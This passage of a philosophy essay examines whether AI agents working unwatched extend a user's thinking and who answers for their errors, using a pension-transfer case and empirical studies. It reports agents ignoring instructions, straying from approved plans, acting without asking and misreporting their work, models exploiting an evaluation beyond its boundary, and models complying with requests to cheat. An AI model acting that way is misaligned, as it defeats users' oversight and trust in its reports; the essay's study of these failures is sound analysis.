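Two other changes to the story lowered the user's blame in ways that are harder to justify. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had failed to run safety tests, participants blamed the user less, even though in this version he had also left the system unsupervised. When they instead described the system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. The groups compared were recruited at different times, so part of the fall could be due to who took part. Participants could have given everyone 100, but people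 seem to treat blame as a fixed amount even when nobody asks them to divide it. They may be right about the developer, and Zimmerman wrong, but it is hard to believe that a user deserves less blame because someone has described his software in more detail.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35 to rate, from 1 to 7, how responsible a human reviewer and an AI system were for a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. The system had either found documents for the reviewer, drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could check and change, or done most of the analysis and left the reviewer to look for obvious procedural errors. As the AI's role grew, the reviewer's rating fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, while the system's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to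 4.76.

The reviewer's authority and opportunity to step in changed along with the system's role, so we can't tell which of these mattered. A human confirmed the recommendation in every version of that experiment, while the hacking system carried out its plan alone in all three versions of the other. Neither experiment compares an assistant whose answer someone reads with an AI agent that does the same task unwatched. We would need that comparison for the accepted and delegated versions of the pension case.

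### One's own mistakes and other people's

In most of these experiments, participants judged strangers. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, ran three experiments with 1,259 people on wrongdoing that involved both a human and an AI system. Participants held the AI system responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's. This looks like a bias, because who is to blame for a transgression can't depend on who is judging it.

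Another set of experiments seems to contradict this. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told 1,801 people in four experiments about two-member bank teams that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The stories didn't reveal which member was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members, and they assigned more to a human whose teammate was an AI system than to one whose teammate was another human. They did so even when they imagined being that human.

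The last of the four experiments lets us compare the two findings. Participants who imagined themselves in the team assigned themselves 55.6 out of 100 points of responsibility if their teammate was an AI system and 45.3 if it was a human. Those who judged a stranger gave the stranger 64.1 and 55.1. People were easier on themselves than on a stranger by 8 to 10 points, whoever the teammate was. They also gave the human 9 or 10 points more when the teammate was an AI system. Self-serving judgment can therefore exist alongside a tendency to hold the human responsible. However, participants had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility for an imaginary loan, and an adviser who faces a real complaint may accept less.

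Nyilasy and colleagues think that people give the human more responsibility because they see AI systems as less free to act otherwise. In the experiment that measured this perception, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. The explanation also fits the swapped roles in the hacking story. But Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, studied how 321 people judged everyday decisions shared with AI. According to Carro and Lagnado's summary, participants tended to hold the AI system more responsible. Results across the experiments are more consistent on what changes people's judgments than on who gets the larger share of responsibility. People hold an AI system more responsible when they know that it chose the harmful act, and tend to hold the human responsible when they don't know who went wrong.

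### Do people see the model as part of the user?

None of these studies directly tested whether participants saw an AI system as part of a person's thinking. Liu and Li came closest by asking whether the legal recommendation reflected the reviewer's own judgment. Agreement fell from 5.66 when the AI system only found documents to 4.70 when it drafted the recommendation and 3.88 when it did most of the analysis. If participants had seen the system as part of the reviewer's thinking, they could have counted its analysis as the reviewer's own, and the ratings needn't have fallen. But participants could more or less read in the stories how much the reviewer had decided. In the last version, the system had also largely replaced the reviewer, as in A←E, so even a supporter of extended cognition might not call it part of the reviewer's thinking.

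The questionnaires may also have influenced the answers. Rating a user and an AI system separately, or moving a slider between them, requires participants to treat them as two parties (A+E). A participant who saw them as one thinker (A[E]) could not report that.

A better test would ask only about the user. Participants could read about an adviser who misses an exit charge for one of three reasons: she forgot it, a model she has used daily for years left it out, or a model she was trying for the first time left it out. In both model versions, she would have to be equally careful and have the same reasons to trust the model. If people see a familiar model as part of her thinking, they should judge the adviser who relied on one more like the adviser who forgot than like the one trying a new model. They should also give her more credit when the familiar model gets the comparison right than when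 the new one does.

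## Whether an agent working unwatched is still part of the user's thinking

In that proposed experiment, the adviser could still read the comparison before using it. In the delegated version of the pension case, she sees nothing until the transfer has gone through. Suppose she tells her AI agent at six in the evening to compare the two transfers and file the better one, then goes home. The agent opens the client's records, compares the transfers without counting the exit charge, picks one and files the forms at two in the morning. Anyone who thinks the model was part of her reasoning during the forty turns has to decide whether it still was while she slept.

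### Four degrees of watching

She might have approved each step before the AI agent took it, approved a plan and left the agent to carry it out, let it file the transfer and checked its work the next morning, or never looked at all. Two of the features that count towards integration, two-way exchange and endorsement, weaken as she watches less.

| How she watches | Two-way exchange | Endorsement before the transfer |
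|---|---|---|
| Approves each step | Possible throughout the work | Of every step, if she considers it |
| Approves a plan | Before the work starts | Of the plan, but not of what the AI agent then does |
| Inspects afterwards | Resumes after the filing | None beyond her instruction |
| Never looks | Ends with her instruction | None beyond her instruction |

If the adviser approves each step, she can question every move before the AI agent makes it, as in the forty-turn conversation, but people may hardly read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming, approved 97% of its requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably safe, so approving them needn't have been careless. To test how closely people read them, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks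 and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers had less to lose than the adviser because they weren't working on their own projects, but that was true throughout the session, so it doesn't explain the decline.

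An adviser might therefore click through fifty approvals without endorsing any of the steps. Even reading each request carefully might not have revealed the exit charge. The AI agent would have asked to open a record, request a valuation and fill in a form, which all look sensible, but it wouldn't have mentioned a fee it hadn't considered.

People seem to think harder about plans than about single actions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. This may be because plans are wrong more often, but plans also describe the work at a level where a person can judge it. If the AI agent had proposed a plan to compare annual fees and tax and then file the cheaper transfer, the adviser might have noticed that it left out exit charges.

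A user's approval of a plan covers an AI agent's actions only if the agent follows the plan. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases in which an AI agent had handled a delegated task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 6,623 such failures. In 11.5% of them, the agent had departed from the expected course, for example by quietly doing something other than what the user had approved. In another 13.0%, it had ignored an explicit instruction. People don't usually post about tasks that went well, so these shares of complaints don't measure how often AI agents stray from their plans.

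If the adviser inspects the work the next morning, she can question the AI agent again and perhaps reverse what it did. She might also read the comparison and come to believe it, but that wouldn't make it a reason she acted on at two in the morning.

Inspection also requires an accurate record. In 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found, the AI agent had misreported its actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it claimed to have updated. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of different types of failure, and the types they rated as more serious tended to be the ones they thought harder to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they estimated how noticeable it would be without trying to catch it. Still, the adviser has a similar problem, since she has little reason to look further when the summary reads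 "transfer filed, lowest fees selected."

It is harder to measure how often people don't look at all. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the AI agent stops or the user interrupts it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but do it differently, and that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

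This is a reasonable interpretation, though the figures don't show what users were doing during the turns they didn't interrupt. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, so many programmers were probably still at their desks, while a sleeping adviser can't intervene. Her task is also unlike most in the data. When Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that AI agents took through its public service for software developers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and almost half were in software engineering. A human seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so people may watch less closely when the work is harder to follow.

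In August 2026, Anthropic made automated checking the default for many Claude Code users. A separate program now reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's systems. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Anthropic benefits commercially when people let its AI agents run longer, but the difference between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss. The checker might make the adviser's AI agent safer, but it wouldn't bring her back into the reasoning, because she would be asleep while one program checked another. The checker might also have let the transfer through, since filing an authorised form for the wrong pension doesn't look like an attack or an accident.

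### Does autonomy rule out extension?

Hernández-Orallo and Vold give two reasons for excluding the overnight work from the adviser's thinking. First, they call a program's lack of autonomy "crucial" to seeing it as an extension of a person rather than a collaborator. Second, they count work as outsourced when someone hands it over in a batch and has no contact with the process, as with the translated novel. Either reason can apply without the other. A colleague on the phone is autonomous but in constant contact, while a spreadsheet that recalculates overnight has neither autonomy nor contact with anyone. Both reasons apply to the adviser's AI agent, which chose its own steps and worked without contact with her.

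Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account of interactive use supports the argument from lack of contact. They observe that when someone uses a program interactively and often, she redesigns the whole task around what the program does well instead of just handing over part of it. Her skills develop in the process. The adviser who worked through the comparison could change her next question based on the last answer, but overnight neither she nor the AI agent could respond to the other.

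The argument from autonomy is weaker. Autonomy comes in degrees, and the chat model in the worked-through version already had some, since it decided which costs to mention. If that much autonomy is too much, the requirement excludes nearly every use of a language model. Hernández-Orallo and Vold don't seem to apply it so strictly. Their list of ways AI could extend cognition includes answering a person's emails and telling an employee, in the best possible way, that he has been fired. A system given a one-line instruction to do this would have to choose the words and perhaps the timing. They may have been imagining drafts that the user approves, but then her approval would explain why the work counted as hers.

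Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, reject the requirement and argue that autonomous systems can extend cognition too. They distinguish constitutive, complementary and substitutive relations between a person and an AI system, adapting a classification of cognitive artefacts from Fasoli's (2017) *Substitutive, Complementary and Constitutive Cognitive Artifacts*. As the names suggest, an artefact can help make up a thought process, assist a process the person carries out, or take the process over.

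One AI agent could stand in all of these relations to the same adviser. It might assist her by collecting fee schedules for a comparison she makes herself. If they built the comparison together, each depending on the other's last contribution, the relation might be constitutive. Overnight, the relation seems to have been substitutive, close to what Hernández-Orallo and Vold write as A←E. So we can agree with Cassinadri and Bianchini that an autonomous system can be part of someone's thinking, and still doubt that this one was part of the adviser's thinking that night.

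Cassinadri and Bianchini also deny that an extension must improve the user's abilities. The definition they criticise describes an extender as something that enables, aids, enhances or improves cognition. Read strictly, it would exclude an AI agent simply because the agent made the adviser's comparison worse, but an extension can work badly, just as a memory can. Excluding the agent would also be too convenient for the adviser, because the errors someone might blame her for would never count as errors in her own thinking.

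Some accounts make it easier for an unwatched AI agent to count as part of the user's thinking. For example, none of the three criteria in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* obviously requires the user to be awake. If the adviser and her AI agent had spent a year adapting to each other, the agent might meet all three while she slept, depending on how continuous the coupling has to be.

Peine and Abhari (2026), in *Agentic AI and Delegation Paradox*, propose that delegating to similar AI agents can extend one person's cognition and cause another's to atrophy, depending on how well each person regulates the delegation. This includes controlling how much authority the system has, which they call "mandate control". If they are right, we can't classify the overnight work by looking only at the software or only at that night. We would need to know whether the adviser had spent the year learning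 what to delegate or had stopped thinking about transfers.

### The unwatched brain

People are absent, in a sense, from much of their own thinking. This is a difficulty for the case against extension so far, which relies heavily on the adviser's absence. Suppose you try to remember an old teacher's name and give up, and it comes to you an hour later while you are washing the dishes. Your own memory found the name, even though you didn't supervise the search, couldn't have approved its steps, and may have forgotten it was going on.

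This is a problem for anyone who accepts the parity principle, which gives no weight to location. If a process in the brain can be part of someone's thinking while she pays no attention to it, then her inattention can't by itself exclude a process in a data centre. Rupert, who defends the embedded view, can avoid the objection by denying that the two locations should be treated alike. Someone who counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind can't give that reply, and has to find another difference between the AI agent and the brain.

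A shared history of learning may be better evidence that the adviser knows how to use the AI agent than that the agent is part of her. One possible difference between the agent and her memory is that her memory developed along with her and she has learned from experience when to rely on it, while the developer trained the agent before she used it. But such a history may not be necessary, because much of what a brain can do, such as recognising that something is a face, may depend little on anything its owner has learned, and we still count those abilities as part of her mind. A long shared history isn't enough either, because most people would say that a married couple have two minds even after forty years of learning from each other. And an AI agent that remembers the adviser's corrections would acquire some shared history after a year.

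Another possible difference is that everything in her brain serves one set of goals, while an AI agent might pursue others. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how an AI agent's goals can diverge from its user's even when it has no interests of its own. The agent has to translate her instruction into something it can act on, and the translation may be incomplete. "File the better transfer" might become "file the transfer with the lowest annual fee", which would explain how the exit charge disappeared.

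However, brains don't always serve a single set of goals. Someone who means to drive to the supermarket may take the turning for work out of habit. The habit is hers, even though it conflicts with what she wanted. So an imperfect match between goals doesn't rule out the AI agent being part of the user's thinking. It would matter more if the AI agent were serving someone else's goals, for example because a pension provider had paid to influence it. In the pension case, the AI agent was trying to do what the user asked and did it badly, much as a person's own reasoning might.

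The AI agent's work is also partly hidden from her, but so is some of her own thinking. Ferreira points out that users can't directly observe an AI agent's uncertainty or unfinished plans, and must infer them from records and results. Nobody can observe how her brain searches for a name either, and an AI agent at least keeps a log.

The ability to take back control is a more promising difference. Your brain searches for the teacher's name unwatched, but when the name comes to you, you can still decide that it is wrong or keep it to yourself. The adviser's AI agent made the comparison and acted on it before she could consider the result. A brain can also produce actions that bypass a person's judgment, as when someone sleepwalks. If the adviser had somehow filed the transfer while sleepwalking, we would hesitate to call the choice her decision, although everything that led to it happened in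 her head. By parity, we should hesitate just as much when the process runs in a data centre.

One could object that people do many things without considering them first. A driver brakes before she has time to think, and we still say that she braked. But she has practised braking for years, and she can usually release the pedal a moment later. It would be strange to demand such fast control over a pension transfer. If the transfer took ten days and the adviser could cancel it at any time, she would have kept some control even while asleep, but she would have used it only if something prompted her to look.

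This reply applies more to the filing than to the comparison. If the AI agent had only compared the transfers overnight and left the result for her to read in the morning, the comparison would have been like the search for the teacher's name. A supporter of extended cognition could count it as part of her thinking if she and the agent were closely enough integrated in other ways. If the agent also files the transfer, the supporter can still say that the comparison was hers, but it is much harder to say that she made the choice, because at six o'clock she had decided only that the agent should file whichever transfer it judged better.

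Separating the two fits the view that an extended mind doesn't require an extended agent, which Tomczyk (2023) defends in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*. On that view, the adviser's thinking might have included the AI's comparison, although she alone remained the agent. That leaves open what to call the filing, which she didn't do herself.

### Delegated human agency

A third description is that the AI agent's acts are "delegated human agency", Fenoglio's term in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), rather than the adviser's thoughts or the acts of an independent agent. People set the objective, the limits and the stopping point, and the system selects and carries out operations within them. When the system works faster than anyone can follow, Fenoglio calls this unsupervised execution, not autonomy, because the system hasn't set any standard for itself.

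Fenoglio tests this description on an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made public in July 2026. During an evaluation, models pursuing a narrow benchmark objective combined several exploits that nobody had foreseen and went outside their intended boundary. He argues that the models were still pursuing the objective people had given them, by a route those people hadn't specified, and had not escaped to follow goals of their own. The overnight transfer was much less dramatic but fits the same description, since the adviser set the aim and the AI agent reached its result by a route she wouldn't have approved.

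This seems a more natural way to describe the filing than calling it her thought. But describing the task as delegated doesn't settle what kind of thing the AI agent is. She could have delegated it to a junior colleague, who would have acted on her behalf and also been an independent agent. To deny that the AI agent is also independent, Fenoglio relies on a further claim, that an agent in the full sense must have a place in a practice where others can challenge its commitments and impose sanctions on it. He says no improvement in a system's capabilities could show that it has such a place. So he would classify a clumsy AI agent and a brilliant one the same way, whether the adviser approved every step or never looked.

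Delegation and extension may also be compatible. A 2026 Chinese journal article, *论人机混合认知系统中人工智能的认知地位* ("On the cognitive status of AI in hybrid human–machine cognitive systems"), argues that AI can function as part of a cognitive system, but only because a human has delegated that role to it. On this view, the adviser could have included the AI agent in her reasoning by delegating the comparison to it. This is plausible for a comparison she goes on to use. It is less plausible that authorising a process is always enough to make it part of her mind, since the same would then be true of any work she authorised her accountant to do.

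Other work from 2026 describes the whole arrangement in which an AI system acts, rather than classing the system as a tool or an independent agent. *Behind the Paper*, a piece about the article *From Assistants to Agents* by the same author, explains that an AI system's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, institutional goals, technical design and supervision. The article therefore treats agency as relational and uses the term "co-agency". *From Fear to Framework*, also by that author, sets out four dimensions of co-agency: who initiates the action, which decisions people delegate and how serious those decisions are, who can monitor or revise the work, and who remains answerable.

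These dimensions show differences that the word "delegated" hides. In the delegated version, the adviser started the process, but the AI agent decided when to file. The decision was serious because it concerned a client's retirement savings, and nobody could revise it overnight. If she had approved a plan first, she would have kept more oversight without changing who started the work. The description also includes her firm, which decided what the AI agent could open and file. But the framework doesn't specify how much oversight is enough, and its author presents it as a way to make such questions visible, not to answer them. It also leaves open whether any of the AI agent's work was part of the adviser's thinking.

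Ferreira draws finer distinctions among AI agents. An autonomous agent pursues goals under nobody's continuing authority. A delegated agent acts for a principal, the person or body it works for, within a mandate that the principal can revoke. "Symbiotic" agency is a type of delegation in which the mandate stays in force over time. The agent remains coupled to the principal's situation, estimates her state and adapts to her within limits she has authorised. The adviser's agent was an ordinary delegate if it had one task to finish. It would be closer to symbiotic if it followed all her clients' pensions for months and could identify the problems she would want to hear about.

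Ferreira's theory treats a symbiotic AI agent and its user as two collaborators (A+E), however closely they are coupled, because one gives a mandate and the other acts under it. Such an agent might seem the best candidate for extended cognition, since it would be constantly available and closely fitted to its user, but people don't grant their own memories a mandate or revoke it when they forget something. Someone could still argue that the coupling matters more than the mandate. Ferreira reports no experiments, though, and so provides no evidence that such closely coupled systems behave like parts of their users.

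The theory is more useful for deciding when an AI agent should act. Ferreira argues that a good assistant must decide whether to act, ask, wait or do nothing, and that being able to carry out a task doesn't determine which is right. If the adviser's AI agent had stopped before filing and left her a question, she could have endorsed or rejected the choice without watching any of the earlier work. Users seem to want agents to check with them more often. Of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, 4.2% involved AI agents taking serious steps without asking, and 1.2% involved agents asking unnecessarily. Participants in their later study rated unnecessary asking among the least serious failures.

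AI agents already ask some questions unprompted. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the company warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that stops only when it is uncertain wouldn't have helped the adviser if it had never considered exit charges. A rule that the agent must always stop before filing would have made it stop even if it had noticed no problem. The adviser would then have found the comparison waiting in the morning, and could have pasted it in unread or started asking about fees.

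## What the user answers for after handing over a task

The adviser was asleep when her AI agent filed the wrong transfer at two in the morning, and the developer had never heard of her client. Whether or not the comparison was part of her thinking, she didn't choose that transfer and couldn't have stopped it after she went to bed. These facts can make it seem that nobody is to blame for the £12,000.

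### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument for this kind of conclusion in 2004, writing about machines that go on learning after their makers have finished with them. We can set it out in steps:

1. A person is to blame for what a machine did only if they had control over it and could foresee what it would do.
2. When a machine learns or chooses its own way of doing a task, sometimes neither its makers nor its users have that control and foresight.
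3. The machine can't be to blame either.
4. So sometimes nobody is to blame for what a machine did.

If the harm nevertheless seems to call for blame, there is a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if such a weapon did something that would be a war crime for a soldier, we couldn't fairly blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the weapon. Sparrow thought that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

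*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (Constantinescu, 2025) surveys several replies from philosophers. Christian List rejects the third step, because he thinks AI systems might bear responsibility as organisations do. But an organisation has members who can apologise and money to repay people with, and the adviser's AI agent has neither. Sven Nyholm argues that a person who directs a machine can be responsible for what it does, much as she can be for what someone does on her behalf. John Danaher accepts that gaps exist but thinks some are welcome, for example when every option is tragic and it would be cruel to blame whoever had to choose. The choice between the two pension transfers wasn't tragic, because one was cheaper.

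The argument also depends on what a person must foresee to be responsible. If she must foresee the particular error, the first step is too demanding, as the case of the drunk driver showed. If she only has to foresee the general kind of harm, the second step is often false. For example, an adviser who lets an AI agent file transfers overnight can foresee that it will sometimes overlook a cost. A gap in responsibility is more plausible when the kind of harm is a surprise, or when everyone took sensible precautions and the harm happened anyway.

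### Giving up the process to get the outcome

Constantinescu argues that AI systems acting in a particular person's place create a new type of responsibility gap. She discusses avatars, digital or robotic stand-ins trained to speak and behave like one individual and to act partly on their own. Such an avatar is a proxy because it both represents the person and replaces her. Paula Sweeney had pointed out that nobody really knows whether a proxy will decide as the person would in a new situation. Constantinescu adds that nobody fully controls what it does either. She argues that this leaves nobody to blame, and she calls the problem a "proxy gap".

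The loss of control comes from what she calls the proxy-control paradox, in which people have to give up control of the process to control the outcome better. Someone who lectures through an avatar that translates her speech can reach an audience she couldn't otherwise address, but only by letting the system choose the words. The adviser gave up control for a similar reason. She wanted the right transfer filed quickly, and checking every step would have taken most of the time she hoped to save.

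Constantinescu compares this with flying on autopilot. When a plane crashes, investigators don't assume the pilots were at fault, but the pilots may be to blame if they switched on the autopilot in conditions where they knew it made errors. She worries that people will skip the investigation when an avatar does harm, because it looks and sounds like someone they can blame. People could easily make the same mistake when an AI agent files forms in the adviser's name.

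She proposes four conditions for holding a person responsible for what their avatar brings about. The person must understand that the AI system will shape what the avatar does, the system's training must fit their values and habits, they must be able to veto its actions, and it must actually give them more control over the outcome. The veto needn't cover every small movement, but the person must be able to decide how much to hand over, both at the start and at specific steps along the way.

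The adviser had a say only at the start, and an off-the-shelf AI agent probably wouldn't meet the condition about training either. So if we applied these conditions, she would not be responsible for the outcome. That seems too lenient, because she chose to let the AI agent file without asking. If giving up a veto were enough to escape responsibility, the most careless way to delegate would also be the safest for the user. The autopilot example suggests asking instead whether she should have handed over the task on those terms.

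### Setting the terms in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops an account of responsibility based on those terms. Its main example is a "secretary agent" that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She would save no time if she had to approve each action, but she could miss things that matter to her if she only reviewed overall patterns occasionally.

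Suppose the secretary agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. Students tend to ask at short notice, so it mostly turns down students. The group leader considers supervising students one of her main duties and would object if she noticed the pattern, but she couldn't see it from any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues therefore want the user to do much of the oversight before the AI agent starts. She writes what they call a normative agenda, inspects what the agent did under it, and revises it for the next round. The following entries illustrate the agenda's four kinds of content.

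| Part of the agenda | Secretary agent | Pension transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Deal with routine correspondence | Find the transfer that leaves the client better off after all charges |
| Limits | Never forward unpublished manuscripts | Read his records and request valuations, but don't file anything |
| Considerations | Supervising students matters more than talking to journalists | Protecting his savings matters more than finishing tonight |
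| Escalation triggers | Ask if refusals start to fall mainly on one group | Stop and ask if a provider's charges are missing |

The adviser's instruction to file the better transfer gave the AI agent a purpose but little else. A fuller agenda could have helped by including a rule about missing charges, which would have covered exit charges even if she hadn't thought of them. The rule would still have depended on the agent noticing that a charge was missing.

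The considerations are reasons that allow exceptions. The group leader may normally ignore unexpected requests from the press, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator. Nobody can list every exception in advance, which is why Baum and colleagues strongly emphasize inspection and revision.

Their account builds on the idea of meaningful human control, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. It has two requirements. First, the system must track the relevant reasons of the relevant people, meaning that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Second, at least one person who designs or operates the system must understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to be responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the second requirement "tracing", though it differs from tracing blame back to an earlier choice.

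A system can track some reasons and miss others. A self-driving car might brake for every pedestrian and still ignore its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues think AI agents are especially likely to miss these broader reasons, so people need to write them down. The adviser could test whether her AI agent tracks her broader reasons by changing the agenda. If she told it to count exit charges and its comparisons stayed the same, it wouldn't be tracking her reasons, even if its output looked sensible.

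It also matters which of the adviser's reasons the AI agent tracks. For Baum and colleagues, meaningful control requires the agent to respond to the reasons her role gives her, such as her duty to protect the client's savings. An agent that perfectly served her wish to get home on time would not meet this standard, even if that wish mattered most to her. This also explains why she is the one who must answer for the agenda, since the duties of her role are hers even if everyone has some reason to care about the client.

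### Answering without fault

Suppose the adviser wrote a good agenda, read the AI agent's records every morning and corrected her instructions whenever she found a problem. One night the agent files a transfer that triggers a charge nobody in the business has seen before. Baum and colleagues say she still owes the client an answer. They call this strict moral answerability, a concept from earlier work by one of them, Maximilian Kiener. It is "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault, like legal offences that require neither intention nor negligence.

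David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The adviser had no such opportunity if she couldn't have foreseen the charge. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. She had no chance to respond at two in the morning, but she could have taken precautions against unexpected costs earlier, and taking precautions is itself a way of responding to the reasons against causing them.

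The adviser can answer by showing that she did nothing wrong, or by admitting a mistake and offering an excuse. She might also deny that the AI agent caused the loss, argue that preventing it was outside her role, or apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The client can demand an answer because the agenda was supposed to protect his interests, and he keeps that right even if nobody can work out why the AI agent chose as it did.

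This doesn't refute the responsibility-gap argument, which concludes that sometimes nobody is to blame. Baum and colleagues accept that a harm can occur without fault, and claim only that someone will always owe an account of harms within the scope of her role. They leave open who should pay. An account is very useful to a client who mainly wants to know what happened, though it may do nothing for one who wants someone to resent. But if the adviser took every sensible precaution, perhaps the client shouldn't resent her.

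### Who answers for which failure

Most losses will be someone's fault. Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways oversight can fail and say who must answer for each. In the pension case, the four failures might look like this.

| Failure | What happens | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The adviser never says that all charges count | The adviser |
| Translation | She says so, but the system turns "all charges" into "annual fees" | The developer |
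| Compliance | The system has the right instruction, but the AI agent doesn't follow it | The developer |
| Inspection | Earlier records show missing charges, but she doesn't read them | The adviser, or the developer if the records are unreadable |

Specification and translation are hard to separate when people give instructions in ordinary language. If the adviser asks for "the better transfer" and the AI agent compares only annual fees, we could say that she left something out or that the agent misinterpreted her request. A human assistant in a pensions office would have known to consider exit charges too. Baum and colleagues point out that people learn such things through training and conversation, and that an AI agent may not have, so the adviser has to spell them out. It is fair to expect this of her as long as AI agents often misinterpret such instructions. If a developer advertises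 an agent that understands the pensions business, the developer bears more of the fault for a misinterpretation.

Both parties may have to answer for the same loss. Baum and colleagues, like Zimmerman, don't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided, and they think the usual result will be too many answerable parties rather than too few.

Baum and colleagues analyse cases in which one person supervises one or more AI agents. They acknowledge that employers may restrict what someone can put in her agenda, but they leave cases with several principals for later work. The pension case is one of these, because the adviser's firm also gave the AI agent instructions. Responsibility in such cases can be unclear even when the facts are known. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which researchers tried to make live AI agents misbehave, found it unclear whether fault lay with an AI agent's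 owner, the person who made the request or the deployer.

### Luck, sham oversight and unreadable records

Suppose two advisers give their AI agents the same incomplete instructions, but only one has a client whose old provider makes an exit charge. That adviser loses £12,000 of her client's money, while the other loses nothing. Baum and colleagues say that each adviser is answerable for how her agent behaves, however things turn out. In practice, the second client has no reason to ask for an explanation, so which adviser has to explain herself depends on luck, even though their instructions were equally incomplete. To judge the advisers and not their luck, we should look at their instructions before anything goes wrong.

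Looking at an agenda isn't enough if the oversight is a sham. The adviser could copy a template, tick a box every morning and have an impressive file to show a regulator. Baum and colleagues admit that their approach could produce this kind of sham, but they reply that she would remain answerable and that ticking boxes wouldn't give her a good answer. An outsider would still have to detect the sham first. One useful sign would be whether inspection had ever changed anything. An adviser who has approved 200 overnight filings without ever changing her instructions probably isn't reading the records, although she may just have an excellent AI agent.

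Other users would read the records if they could. Baum and colleagues require a system's records to be manageable for the person who has to inspect them, so a million justifications that no human could get through would not count. They say people should postpone using a system for high-risk work until it meets this and their other requirements, and they think current AI agents probably don't. This is strict but reasonable for the adviser, because she could have let the AI agent prepare the comparison and filed the transfer herself.

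It is harder to hold a man responsible for what his AI agent does when he uses it for his personal affairs and can't make sense of its logs. If the agent sends a neighbour a threatening letter, the neighbour can reasonably expect him to explain what he asked for and to stop it from happening again. But he may well have an excuse, and the developer that sold him an agent he couldn't supervise would then be more responsible than he is.

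### Do vague instructions excuse?

The users discussed so far wanted their AI agents to behave well, but a user might also leave an instruction vague because she would rather not say what she wants. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for each point reported. Someone who rolled a two and reported a six therefore gained four extra cents by lying.

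Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report for them. One group wrote a rule for each possible roll. Another chose a set of example reports to train the program to report honestly, cheat sometimes or cheat a lot. A third turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The results were very similar in an experiment with 597 people and in a second with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate.

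| How the rolls were reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | About 95% |
| By a program following the participant's rules | About 75% |
| By a program trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| By a program with a goal set on the dial | About 15% |

People were less honest when they didn't have to state the lie explicitly. The figure for people who set a dial probably exaggerates this, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, and moving the dial one notch towards profit counted as partly cheating. The sums of money were also tiny. But even people who had to write explicit rules cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected.

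Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the participants' own description, and participants didn't reliably ask the model to cheat more than the human. In another experiment, on reporting income for tax, participants intended a model to declare 82.9% of the income on average and a human to declare 85.0%.

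The recipients differed much more. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, humans complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, although they were paid to follow instructions. The models complied in about 95% of cases in the die game and 60% in the tax experiment. These models were from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance with dishonest instructions the most. Someone who gives an employee a dishonest instruction may be stopped by the employee's refusal, but shouldn't count on a model to refuse.

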